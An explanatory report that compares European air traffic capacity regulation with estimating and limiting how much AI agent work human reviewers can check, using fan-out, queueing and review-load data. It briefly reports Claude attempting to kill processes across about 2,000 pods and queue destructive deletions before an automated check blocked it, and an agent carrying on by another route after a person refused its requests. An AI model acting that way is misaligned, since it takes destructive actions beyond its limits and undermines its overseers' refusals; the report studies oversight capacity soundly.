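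EUROCONTROL estimates that its revised capacity and weather procedures had saved 2.02 million minutes of en-route delay in 2026 by 2 August. Total delay fell by about 1.8 million minutes between the two summers, so if this uncertain estimate is right, delay would have risen slightly without the procedures. EUROCONTROL also says that most providers opened the sectors they had promised.

Delay still depended heavily on the weather, as two consecutive weeks in July show. The network handled a record 37,640 flights on 10 July, in a week when en-route delay averaged 2.10 minutes per flight. The following week the average rose to 3.8 minutes, and storms caused 55% of the delay, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2026* (2026).

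### Centres that were still short

Marseille had 2.6 minutes of en-route delay per flight in 2025, slightly more than in 2018 and twice as much as any other centre. Capacity and staffing caused 73% of Marseille's delay. Reims followed with 1.3 minutes and Barcelona with 1.2. Karlsruhe's delay fell from 2.17 minutes per flight in 2018 to 0.8 in 2025.

The same places were still causing delay in 2026. In one week of June, France produced 28% of Europe's en-route delay, most of it at Reims, Marseille and Brest. EUROCONTROL blamed limited capacity, staff shortages and the French provider's introduction of a new system, 4-FLIGHT. Barcelona caused 13.6% and Athens 9.5%. Athens was short of staff and had more traffic because of war in the Middle East. Euronews' *35,959 flights a day* (2026) describes Europeans choosing holidays closer to home, including in Greece.

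Britain's main air traffic control provider, NATS, handled 23.4% of Europe's traffic in July 2026 but caused only 3.5% of the delay, according to CANSO's *Busiest summer since 2019 in UK* (2026). British traffic had not grown as traffic in southern Europe had, and in 2025 it was still 2% below its 2019 level.

Maastricht, the third-largest source of en-route delay in 2018, more than halved its delay in summer 2026. Orban (2026), in *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*, reports that it handled 842,259 flights from May to September, about as many as a year earlier. At Karlsruhe in 2018, delay had doubled while traffic fell slightly. Traffic volume therefore doesn't explain the change at either centre. Karlsruhe had clearly lost sectors, while Maastricht may have benefited from better weather as well as added capacity. EUROCONTROL has also been expanding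 Maastricht's training programme with schools in France and Copenhagen, according to Ryan, in *EUROCONTROL MUAC Handles Record Summer Traffic*, but new recruits need two years of training, so they will mainly help in later summers.

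## Cost and delay targets, and the pressure they put on declared capacity

The providers whose staff shortages caused much of Europe's summer delay also declare how much traffic their sectors can handle. Airlines pay those providers through route charges, and European regulators compare them on cost and delay. A provider can therefore gain or lose from the capacity it declares, regardless of how much traffic its controllers can handle.

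### Two flights an hour more or less

Suppose 44 flights an hour plan to enter a sector for three hours, and 34 an hour after that. The total delay depends heavily on the declared capacity:

| Declared capacity per hour | Longest queue (flights) | Hours until the queue clears | Total delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 7.5 | 4,050 |
| 40 | 12 | 5 | 1,800 |
| 42 | 6 | 3.75 | 675 |

Raising the declared capacity from 40 to 42 cuts the delay by more than 60% without adding controllers. Everyone gains if the controllers could already handle 42. Otherwise, the provider has reduced delay, which EUROCONTROL publishes every week, by accepting a risk of overload that outsiders can hardly see.

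Lowering the declared capacity to 38 more than doubles the delay. It also gives controllers a wider margin, and a bad delay record helps a centre argue for more staff. Flynn and colleagues found declared capacities at Maastricht both above and below the simulated ones, but they could not infer motives from this comparison.

EUROCONTROL uses a delay target, among other inputs, to calculate the capacity each centre should provide in future years, according to Zenner. A centre can provide more capacity by opening more sectors or by raising the declared capacity of existing ones, and raising declared capacity is quicker than training controllers. After summer 2025, EUROCONTROL recommended both more recruitment and higher sector capacities, according to Airline Economics. A higher declared capacity may be sound if routes have become simpler or the software has improved.

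### Targets for 2025 to 2029

The Single European Sky performance scheme sets five-year targets for safety, environment, capacity and cost. They apply to providers in the EU, Norway and Switzerland, each of which has a monopoly in its own airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) contains the current targets. The table compares them with the Network Manager's delay forecast of early 2025, taken from the *Performance Review Report* (2025) of the Performance Review Commission, an independent body that advises EUROCONTROL.

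| Year | Delay target (minutes per flight) | Delay forecast (minutes per flight) | Change in unit cost | Limit on extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.9 | 2.54 | −1.2% | 2.80% |
| 2026 | 0.7 | 1.96 | −1.2% | 2.75% |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 1.52 | −1.2% | 2.71% |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 1.22 | −1.2% | 2.68% |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 1.03 | −1.2% | 2.66% |

The forecast is more than double the target in every year, although it leaves out strikes and equipment failures. It includes 0.49 minutes for weather, which is almost the whole target for 2028. The result for 2025 was 1.7 minutes, better than forecast but nearly twice the target. The committee of member states gave a negative opinion on the decision setting the targets and an appeal committee gave no opinion, so the European Commission adopted the targets without their support.

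The cost target applies to the planned cost per service unit. A flight's service units are the distance it flies in a country's airspace, in hundreds of kilometres, multiplied by the square root of the aircraft's maximum take-off weight divided by 50 tonnes. A 72-tonne aircraft that crosses 1,000 km of that airspace counts as 12 units (10 × √(72/50)).

The European Commission's baseline for 2024 was €7.1 billion in costs for 128.9 million units, or €55.07 per unit in 2022 prices. Five cuts of 1.2% bring the unit cost to €51.84. But the Commission expects 14% more units by 2029, so total spending can still rise by about 8%, to €7.65 billion. It accepted that costs had to grow to pay for recruiting and training controllers, but its target requires them to grow more slowly than traffic.

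### Bonuses and penalties

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* requires each country's plan to include a bonus for low delay and a penalty for high delay. The national supervisory authority sets a target value for the provider and a narrow band around it in which neither applies. Delay below the band raises the provider's charges two years later, and delay above it lowers them. The bonus cannot exceed 2% of the year's planned costs, which is €10 million for a provider with planned costs of €500 million. The maximum penalty must be at least as large as the maximum bonus.

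The penalty reaches its maximum when delay is only slightly above target. Suppose a provider's target and the Network Manager's reference value for it are both 0.30 minutes per flight. The full penalty applies once delay is 0.055 minutes above target (0.04 plus 5% of 0.30), which is 0.355 minutes. If the provider's delay were 2 minutes per flight, it would pay the same penalty and save nothing by halving the delay. The scheme therefore gives providers close to their target the strongest financial reason to raise a sector's declared capacity, and the worst performers very little financial reason to improve.

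The authority may also limit the scheme to certain causes of delay, including capacity, staffing and equipment but not weather or strikes. The Performance Review Commission notes that many states exclude weather, which caused more than a third of en-route delay in 2024. The local flow position makes the final decision on the cause of a delay, so when storms and a staff shortage both contributed, the exclusion makes it cheaper to record the cause as weather.

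### Who reviews the national plans

The national supervisory authority drafts the plan and the state submits it to the European Commission, which assesses it with help from the Performance Review Body. The Commission compares the planned delay with the Network Manager's reference value. It compares unit costs with the European trend over one and two periods, and with the costs of similar providers. It does not examine the declared capacity of a sector in any of these tests.

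If a state's targets fail, it has three months to revise them. If doubts remain, the European Commission opens a detailed examination and can order corrections. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Switzerland to lower its cost targets and reduce its planned costs, especially for 2029. The five-year period for these targets had already begun in January, and draft targets apply provisionally until a state adopts its final plan.

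### Did cost targets cause the shortage of controllers?

In *For a safe, sustainable, affordable and performant European sky* (2025), the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) argues that staff make up most of a provider's expenses, so pressure on costs leads it to cut staff or postpone training. ETF calls the regulatory framework "the primary cause" of the lack of capacity, but doesn't estimate how many fewer recruits any provider took on because of the targets.

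The rules let a state exceed the cost trend if it spends the extra money only on measures needed to meet its delay target. In ATCEUC's *RP4 Performance Plan Assessment* (2025), six staff organisations, including two controllers' groups, say they fear that the European Commission will not count training, reserve staff or preparation for retirements as such measures. The interpretation matters because a trainee adds to costs years before adding to capacity.

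Providers also say that pressure to lower costs has limited their ability to invest in capacity, according to CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic* (2025). But CANSO also reports that the actual unit cost in 2024 was €46.62, 6% below the target of €49.48. This gap makes it harder to argue that the target left providers no money to spare, though it does not prove that they had any, because unit costs fall when traffic exceeds the forecast.

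The Performance Review Body blames the providers' own planning and delivery. The Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) gives several pieces of evidence:

- From 2015 to 2019, actual unit costs averaged 9% below the targets.
- In the same period, providers charged airlines €371 million, in 2009 prices, for investments they did not make. Most kept the money, as the rules then allowed.
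- At the end of 2022, providers had 2% fewer controllers than planned.
- About 45% of en-route delay in 2022 arose because centres did not open sectors that they had opened on other days.
- Some providers received permission to exceed the cost targets in order to add capacity, and delays at their centres continued.

A group of academics also estimated for the body that providers could do the same work for 16% less.

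On average, then, providers spent less than the targets allowed. But they wrote their staffing plans knowing that the European Commission would assess the cost, so coming within 2% of a plan is weak evidence that the plan provided enough staff. Persistent delay after a cost exception is also weak evidence, because training takes so long. In October 2018, during a year of record delay, the Performance Review Body recommended unit costs for 2024 that were 23% below the 2019 target, according to the European Commission (2018). The targets first adopted for 2020 to 2024 required cuts of 1.9% a year, or about 9% in all.

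Cost pressure probably made the shortage of controllers worse, although some centres coped under the same scheme. Falls in traffic contributed at least as much. Providers cut recruitment after 2008, and during the pandemic many reduced or stopped training, even for centres that were already short of controllers.

Airlines have concentrated on what the shortage costs them. IATA's *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026) estimates that delays have cost airlines and passengers €17.5 billion since 2015, with more than half due to a few providers, particularly those of France and Germany. IATA's *Delays caused by European ANSPs cost EUR 17.5 billion* (2026) counts only delays from causes that IATA considers within providers' control, which include strikes but not weather. These figures don't show whether cheaper air traffic control, which airlines also want, contributed to the delays.

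The Performance Review Commission concludes that delay, which cost €2.8 billion in 2024, has cost airlines far more than pressure on unit costs has saved them. The current targets would save about €476 million in 2029 compared with an unchanged unit cost (€3.23 on each of 147.5 million units). Reducing delay by about 17% from its 2024 level would save as much.

### What the margin against overload costs

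A provider that wants to avoid overload has to leave much of its declared capacity unused. Wangnick measured this margin in *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs* (2020), using minute-by-minute records from the Maastricht centre, where Wangnick worked. An open sector there held about 9 aircraft on average, a little over half its occupancy limit. That average was around twice the figure at comparable centres.

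Flights enter a sector almost at random, even when flow managers control the hourly rate, because take-off times vary, aircraft climb at different speeds, and controllers upstream turn some of them. Wangnick found that most sectors' occupancy closely resembled a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random arrivals. Under that distribution, a sector that averages 9 aircraft is above a limit of 18 for 0.24% of the time, or 9 seconds an hour. Raising the average by a third, to 12, makes the time above the limit about 15 times as long, at 3.7%, or more than two minutes an hour.

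In one Maastricht sector, the aircraft count exceeded the sustained limit 1.3% of the time and the peak limit 0.3% of the time. When Wangnick counted each aircraft only for the part of the minute it spent in the sector, these shares fell to 0.30% and 0.04%. Regulators would have to agree on how to count aircraft before they could compare centres.

Extra capacity also becomes more expensive as a centre opens more sectors. Each open sector needs an average of 3.3 controllers on duty, although only two work it at a time, and each further split adds less capacity. In 2017 the centre briefly divided its Brussels airspace into seven sectors, which together held fewer aircraft on average than six had. Wangnick concludes that a lack of staff no longer explains delays at the busiest times in the densest airspace. One short trial is weak evidence for this, because traffic may have been light on those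 days and the study did not examine delay.

The study also shows that a small increase in the figure for each sector can save a provider whole teams of controllers. Between 2017 and 2019, average occupancy rose by less than one aircraft when the same number of sectors was open, but the overall average rose from 8.3 to 9.3 because the centre could more often manage with fewer sectors.

### Safeguards on the number

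Controllers' agreement is the most direct protection against a declared capacity that is too high, though controllers have less reason to object to one that is too low. American centres now need that agreement for any change to a sector's baseline alert value, whereas the older rules exempted small changes. In Europe, the rules for national performance plans require authorities to consult providers, airlines and, where relevant, airports, but do not mention controllers. ETF wants the performance scheme to track whether staff took part in a change and agreed to it.

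If the reasons for a change are written down, others can check it later. The FAA now requires written reasons, but the analysts who studied Miami's alert values had none. In Europe, the Performance Review Commission has complained that delay records obscure the role of staffing. In March 2025 it welcomed a forthcoming code for delays that more controllers could have reduced, but regretted that there was no equivalent code for weather.

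Safety targets are meant to stop providers from meeting their other targets at the expense of safety. In their joint plan for 2015 to 2019, Britain and Ireland attached no bonus or penalty to safety because it overrides the other aims (UK-Ireland FAB (2014)). The European safety target is based on grades for each provider's safety management, from A to D (the highest), assessed largely by questionnaire. By 2029 providers must reach D for managing risk and C in four other areas, including safety culture.

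These grades measure procedures, and a provider can earn a good grade without showing how often its sectors were overloaded. In 2015, the first year of an earlier set of targets, 30 of 31 providers already met the safety culture target. The EU's aviation safety agency has since made the grades harder to earn. The national authority that drafts the safety targets also drafts those for cost and delay, so oversight is not fully separate. Between 2020 and 2023, air traffic management contributed to no reported accident involving an aircraft over 2,250 kg in the EUROCONTROL area. That is reassuring, but accidents are too rare to reveal that a sector's declared capacity is two flights too high.

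National authorities also report on performance by 1 June each year, according to the Performance Review Board's *Monitoring of performance*. The board, which now does the Performance Review Body's work, analyses the results. Such reviews have repeatedly found the same shortage, but the shortage has persisted. The capacity plans agreed with providers have fallen short of the required service since 2014.

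Annual reviews measure capacity by delay, so they are also more likely to expose a declared capacity that is too low than one that is too high. Wangnick proposed that the scheme require centres to monitor how often occupancy exceeds their limits. The Network Manager already receives the flight tracks and sector opening times needed to do this for other centres.

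## Estimating how much agent work one person can review

Air navigation providers can estimate how much traffic a controller can handle because analysts know most of the controller's tasks and can time them. A similar estimate is possible for people who check AI agents' work, though the data are much weaker. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* defines AI agents as AI systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. A coding agent, for example, can take a request to fix a bug, read the program's files, run commands, edit the code and test the result with few further instructions. Most of the evidence on reviewing agents comes from programming, where people already checked each other's work and software kept a record of it.

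### What a reviewer checks

A person can review an agent's work before, during or after the job. Many coding agents ask permission for single actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. Some present a plan first, and the person approves all its steps at once. Others finish the work and submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can examine before merging it into the main program. A person can also leave several agents running, watch their progress and step in when one gets stuck or goes wrong.

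Review capacity is how much agent work the available people can check to a stated standard in a given time. For permission requests and pull requests, it is a rate, like a sector's entry count. For someone watching agents, it is the number of agents they can watch at once, like an occupancy count. The figure means little without the standard, because a reviewer can approve hundreds of pull requests a day without reading them.

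Permission requests are quick to answer but often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, usually come with rarer kinds of approval. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

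### How much there is to review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own code in the prospectus for its share sale. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that is used without human changes.

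If an engineer in 2024 spent 30 minutes a day reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 22.5 hours a day. Anthropic's engineers must therefore read much faster, leave much of the code unread or rely on software to check it. The prospectus lists code review among the tasks Claude takes part in.

The figure of 45 may overstate the growth in work that needs review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. A rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter is possible, but the two figures may measure different things. A few engineers running many agents can raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated only about a fourfold increase in output.

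Use of coding agents has also grown elsewhere. Anthropic found in research on its coding agent, Claude Code, that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025.

The best evidence on reviewers' time comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often some review problems occurred and whether they had become more or less common.

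| Problem | Share who met it at least half the time | Now more often | Now less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of changes was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. These are reports from the 9% of invited developers who answered, not counts of defects. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to answer, or too busy to answer.

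AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests received no review.

Using AI for some of the checking has not clearly made it easier for reviewers to keep up. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt these tools, which would explain the difference even if the tools did not cause it.

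### Approving more and commenting less

A pull request can wait in a queue, unlike an aircraft in flight, so overloading a reviewer may lead to longer waits, shallower checks or both. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists workload among the strongest influences on review quality and on how long changes take to merge.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest, and combined the results across people, for 11,429 reviews in total. The share of approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to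 13.5 hours.

Better agents could explain part of this, because better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, but they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against this explanation because later agents should have been better. Pull requests also stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not just receiving smaller changes. The researchers think the most likely cause is habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned which changes they could trust.

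To test directly whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

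Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who clicked through quickly would also have reached 50 requests sooner. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose when to insert the command, so the comparison may partly be between careful and careless testers. Testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Even so, 17% is a low rate for people who had seen few requests and knew they were being evaluated.

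Anthropic published the study to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic did not report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would catch all the dangerous commands, so the detection rate alone is not enough to compare people with software.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most commands are presumably safe, so a 97% approval rate could be right. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found an error. Still, the difference is a reason to think that people pay more attention to a plan than to one of many commands.

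Users could face hundreds of approval requests in a session, and many avoid them. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved requests that told the user too little. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

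Refusing an action can create more work for the reviewer. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still keeping to the limit those refusals were meant to set.

### Fan-out: how many agents one person can watch

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem since the early 2000s. In Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, fan-out is a way to measure how much of a person's attention each robot needs. It estimates how many robots one person can handle at once:

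fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls too far. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a coding agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 5 (20 ÷ 5 + 1). While the person deals with one agent, the other four can keep working.

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first gave simulated search robots random goals and timed how long each robot ran before it stopped or reached its goal. These times were much longer than people left the robots alone in practice. People redirected a robot when they saw trouble ahead, gave it shorter tasks than it could handle, and watched it even when it needed no help.

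The same could happen with coding agents. Suppose an agent can work for two hours without help and each intervention takes 5 minutes. The formula gives a fan-out of 25. But if the user doesn't trust the agent and checks on it every 15 minutes, the fan-out is only 4. A better agent does not raise the fan-out until the user is willing to leave it alone for longer.

Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. A person with one robot hardly has to do the first two. Interaction times measured with one agent will therefore underestimate the time needed by someone switching between five.

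The formula also leaves out waiting. If two agents need help at once, one has to wait, and an agent can go wrong for some time before anyone notices. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to interaction time and tested this in a simulation where one person supervised four unmanned aircraft. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. In a highly automated version, where people mainly handled exceptions, the cut was 36%. Most of the waiting happened because people did not notice that an aircraft needed them.

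For the agent that works for 20 minutes, adding 2 minutes for switching and 3 for waiting cuts the fan-out from 5 to 3:

| Estimate | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 20 ÷ 5 + 1 | 5.0 |
| With 2 minutes of switching | 20 ÷ 7 + 1 | 3.9 |
| With 3 minutes of waiting as well | 20 ÷ 10 + 1 | 3.0 |

The switching and waiting times are illustrative, and both would change with the number of agents. Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to give an upper limit, not an exact prediction. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) still found existing fan-out models too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

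These waits can occur even when average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. At 30.8%, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If each robot needed help independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time, even though the operator would be idle for most of the day.

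If an agent stops to ask a question, a slow reply only delays its work. Slow review matters more when an agent has misunderstood its task, because it may carry on. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands before they ran, but a person glancing at the session every 15 minutes could easily have been too late.

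### A worked estimate for pull requests

For finished work, a calculation like Brazil's radio-time formula gives a first estimate:

items per week = reviewer hours × 60 × allowed share of time ÷ average minutes per item

Suppose a developer has 8 hours a week for review, the middle of the range Newman and colleagues found. If checking may take up 70% of that time, the developer has 336 minutes for it. The rest is for switching between items, answering authors' questions and taking breaks. Suppose also that an ordinary pull request takes 20 minutes, a difficult one takes 60, and one in five is difficult. The average is then 28 minutes (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60), so the developer can review 12 pull requests a week.

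One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees could produce five pull requests a day with AI, or 25 in a working week. At that pace, one developer would take up the review time of two colleagues. If the 11.8% increase in review rounds raised the minutes per item by the same percentage, the reviewer's capacity would fall from 12 items a week to just under 11.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above.

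| Input | Starting value | Less favourable value | Items a week | More favourable value | Items a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours a week | 8 | 6 | 9.0 | 10 | 15.0 |
| Allowed share of time | 70% | 60% | 10.3 | 90% | 15.4 |
| Minutes for an ordinary item | 20 | 40 | 7.6 | 10 | 16.8 |
| Minutes for a difficult item | 60 | 120 | 8.4 | 30 | 15.3 |
| Share of difficult items | 20% | 40% | 9.3 | 10% | 14.0 |

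This estimate is too uncertain for an air traffic provider to run a sector on. The capacity ranges from 3 pull requests a week, if all five inputs take their less favourable values, to 45 if they all take their more favourable ones.

Reviewer hours are the best-known input, although the survey recorded the hours developers remembered spending, not the hours they could sustain. The allowed share has less support. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and EUROCONTROL uses the same figure for controllers. But those people were supervising vehicles or aircraft, so 70% may not suit someone reading code.

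The share of difficult items depends on the project and on what makes an item difficult. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and change size to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to review. The 20% that its model ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones. A team could give these to its most experienced reviewers, but 31% of the high-effort items would be among the rest. Effort is also a poor guide to danger, since a short change that looks fine can break something important. In the same data, 28.3% of pull requests merged instantly, which could mean they were simple or nobody read them closely.

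Minutes per item is the weakest input, because nobody has measured well how long a reviewer needs to find a given share of the defects in agent-written code. Timing reviewers at work would not be enough, because a team that has started to skim would record short times and the formula would then overstate its capacity.

Even with good averages, the formula ignores dependencies between pull requests. Newman and colleagues describe teams with several unfinished changes that depend on each other, so that nobody can tell how merging one will affect the rest. A count of pull requests leaves out the extra work this creates, much as a count of aircraft leaves out traffic complexity. It is also hard to substitute one reviewer for another, because knowing the code is among the strongest predictors of finding defects in it. A colleague from another team may have time to review but not know the code,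 like a controller who has not qualified on a sector.

The formula works even less well for permission requests. If reading one properly takes 30 seconds, a person who can spend 70% of each hour reviewing could handle 84 an hour. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 requests, so a reviewer's attention can lapse before they reach the limit the formula gives.

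To measure the missing relationship between workload and the share of defects found, companies could plant known defects in a sample of pull requests and vary how many pull requests each reviewer receives. If reviewers found 80% of the defects at 8 pull requests a week, 70% at 12 and 40% at 20, a company that required 70% would set the capacity at 12. The planted defects would have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, including subtle ones, and someone would have to remove any missed defects before the code was released to users.

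## Limiting agent work to what people can review

A company that has estimated its review capacity can try to keep its agents' output below that limit, as flow managers keep traffic below a sector's declared capacity. It can hold work before an agent starts, partway through, or when the results are ready. It can also send work elsewhere or limit how much each team may launch.

### Where to hold the work back

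Delaying the start of tasks resembles a ground delay program. If a reviewer can check 10 items a day and 14 tasks are ready on Monday, the software starts 10 and gives the other four a start time on Tuesday. People can still change or cancel a task that has not started. But one agent may finish in 20 minutes and another in six hours, so tasks started at even intervals can still finish close together.

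A cap on unfinished work resembles an occupancy limit. Suppose a team always has its maximum of 20 items in progress or awaiting review, and its reviewers finish 10 a day. By Little's law, each item takes an average of two days from start to the end of review (20 ÷ 10). The cap needs no forecast, because agents start fewer items when reviews slow down, such as when a reviewer is ill. Yeret Agility's *WIP Limits in Scrum with Kanban* recommends a strict limit on the "ready for review" column of a team's task board, so that developers stop writing new code and help with reviews. *The Orchestration Tax is You* likewise advises developers to match their number of agents to the rate at which they can review.

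Releasing finished results at a steady rate resembles metering. *Rate Limiting and Throttle*, a design pattern for agent systems, gives the example of letting at most five items an hour into the queue for human review. The rest wait and may not skip review. This keeps 30 results from reaching the reviewer at once, but it does not reduce the total number to review. Five an hour would also be far too many for pull requests that take 28 minutes each to review, the average assumed in the earlier estimate of review capacity.

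Sending work to another reviewer resembles rerouting, and it helps only if that person has time and knows the code. Sending low-risk work to automated checks is more like level capping, because it takes the work out of the busy queue.

Limiting what each team may launch is like allocating airport slots. A company with 100 review hours a week could give five teams 20 hours each, and each team would have reason to use its hours on the work it values most. But a team might launch unimportant tasks to avoid losing its allowance, as airlines have flown small aircraft to keep their slots.

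### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can check 10 items a day on average. The simplest queueing model assumes that items arrive at random and independently, and that most reviews are short but a few take much longer. The reviewer takes items in order and never speeds up. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in working days, is then:

time = 1 ÷ (items the reviewer can check per day − items arriving per day)

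| Items arriving per day | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review | Average time to end of review | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 days | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 days | 2 days | 19 |
| 11 | all of it | no stable average | no stable average | grows by about 1 a day |

For a reviewer who can check 10 items a day, a 19% increase in load, from 8 items a day to 9.5, makes the wait almost five times as long. Idle time can't be saved for a busy day, so the queue shrinks only as fast as spare capacity allows. If five extra items arrive at once, the reviewer needs about two and a half days to clear them at 8 items a day, and ten days at 9.5.

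If 11 items arrive each day and the reviewer can finish 10, the backlog grows by one item a day on average. After 100 working days, about 100 items are waiting, and a new one waits about 10 days. After 200 days, the wait is about 20 days. The wait has no stable average because it keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

Smoothing the work helps in the first two cases. The waits would halve if every review took the same time, and would disappear if items also arrived at even intervals. Smoothing cannot help in the third case. If the company starts only 9.5 tasks a day while its teams still want 11, the list of unstarted tasks grows by 1.5 a day and someone has to decide which ones to drop.

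The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer never speeds up. In Yu and colleagues' study, GitHub reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience. A queue that stays short may therefore mean that reviews have become shallower, so a company has to measure how many defects its reviewers find as well as how long items wait.

### Limits that projects and companies already use

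Open-source projects, whose code anyone can offer to change, had to act early because they do not control how many agents outsiders run. GitHub (2026) notes that a pull request can now be generated in seconds. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. It found 281 policies, of which 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. In *You can contribute if you* (2026), 34 of the projects with bans (81%) gave the burden on maintainers, who review and look after the code, as a reason.

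The browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026, after the drawing tool tldraw and OpenAI's Codex had closed or restricted outside code contributions (Shigeoka, 2026, *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*). GitHub added settings in February that let projects restrict pull requests or turn them off. RedMonk reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after paying out $86,000 in six years.

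Closing a project in this way sets the limit for outsiders at zero, which protects reviewers but also turns away good contributions. It also does not necessarily limit agents. In tldraw's *stay away from my trash*, the founder says the team itself writes code with AI tools, and asks why it would want outsiders to do the easy part.

There is little evidence on whether milder policies work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. This may be because projects that already reviewed carefully were more likely to write a policy.

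The clearest numerical limit comes from scientific publishing. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) announced a stopgap limit of two submissions per person per month from 1 October in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. According to Gault (2026), arXiv's advisory council chair said that a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take moderators' time (闻乐, 2026).

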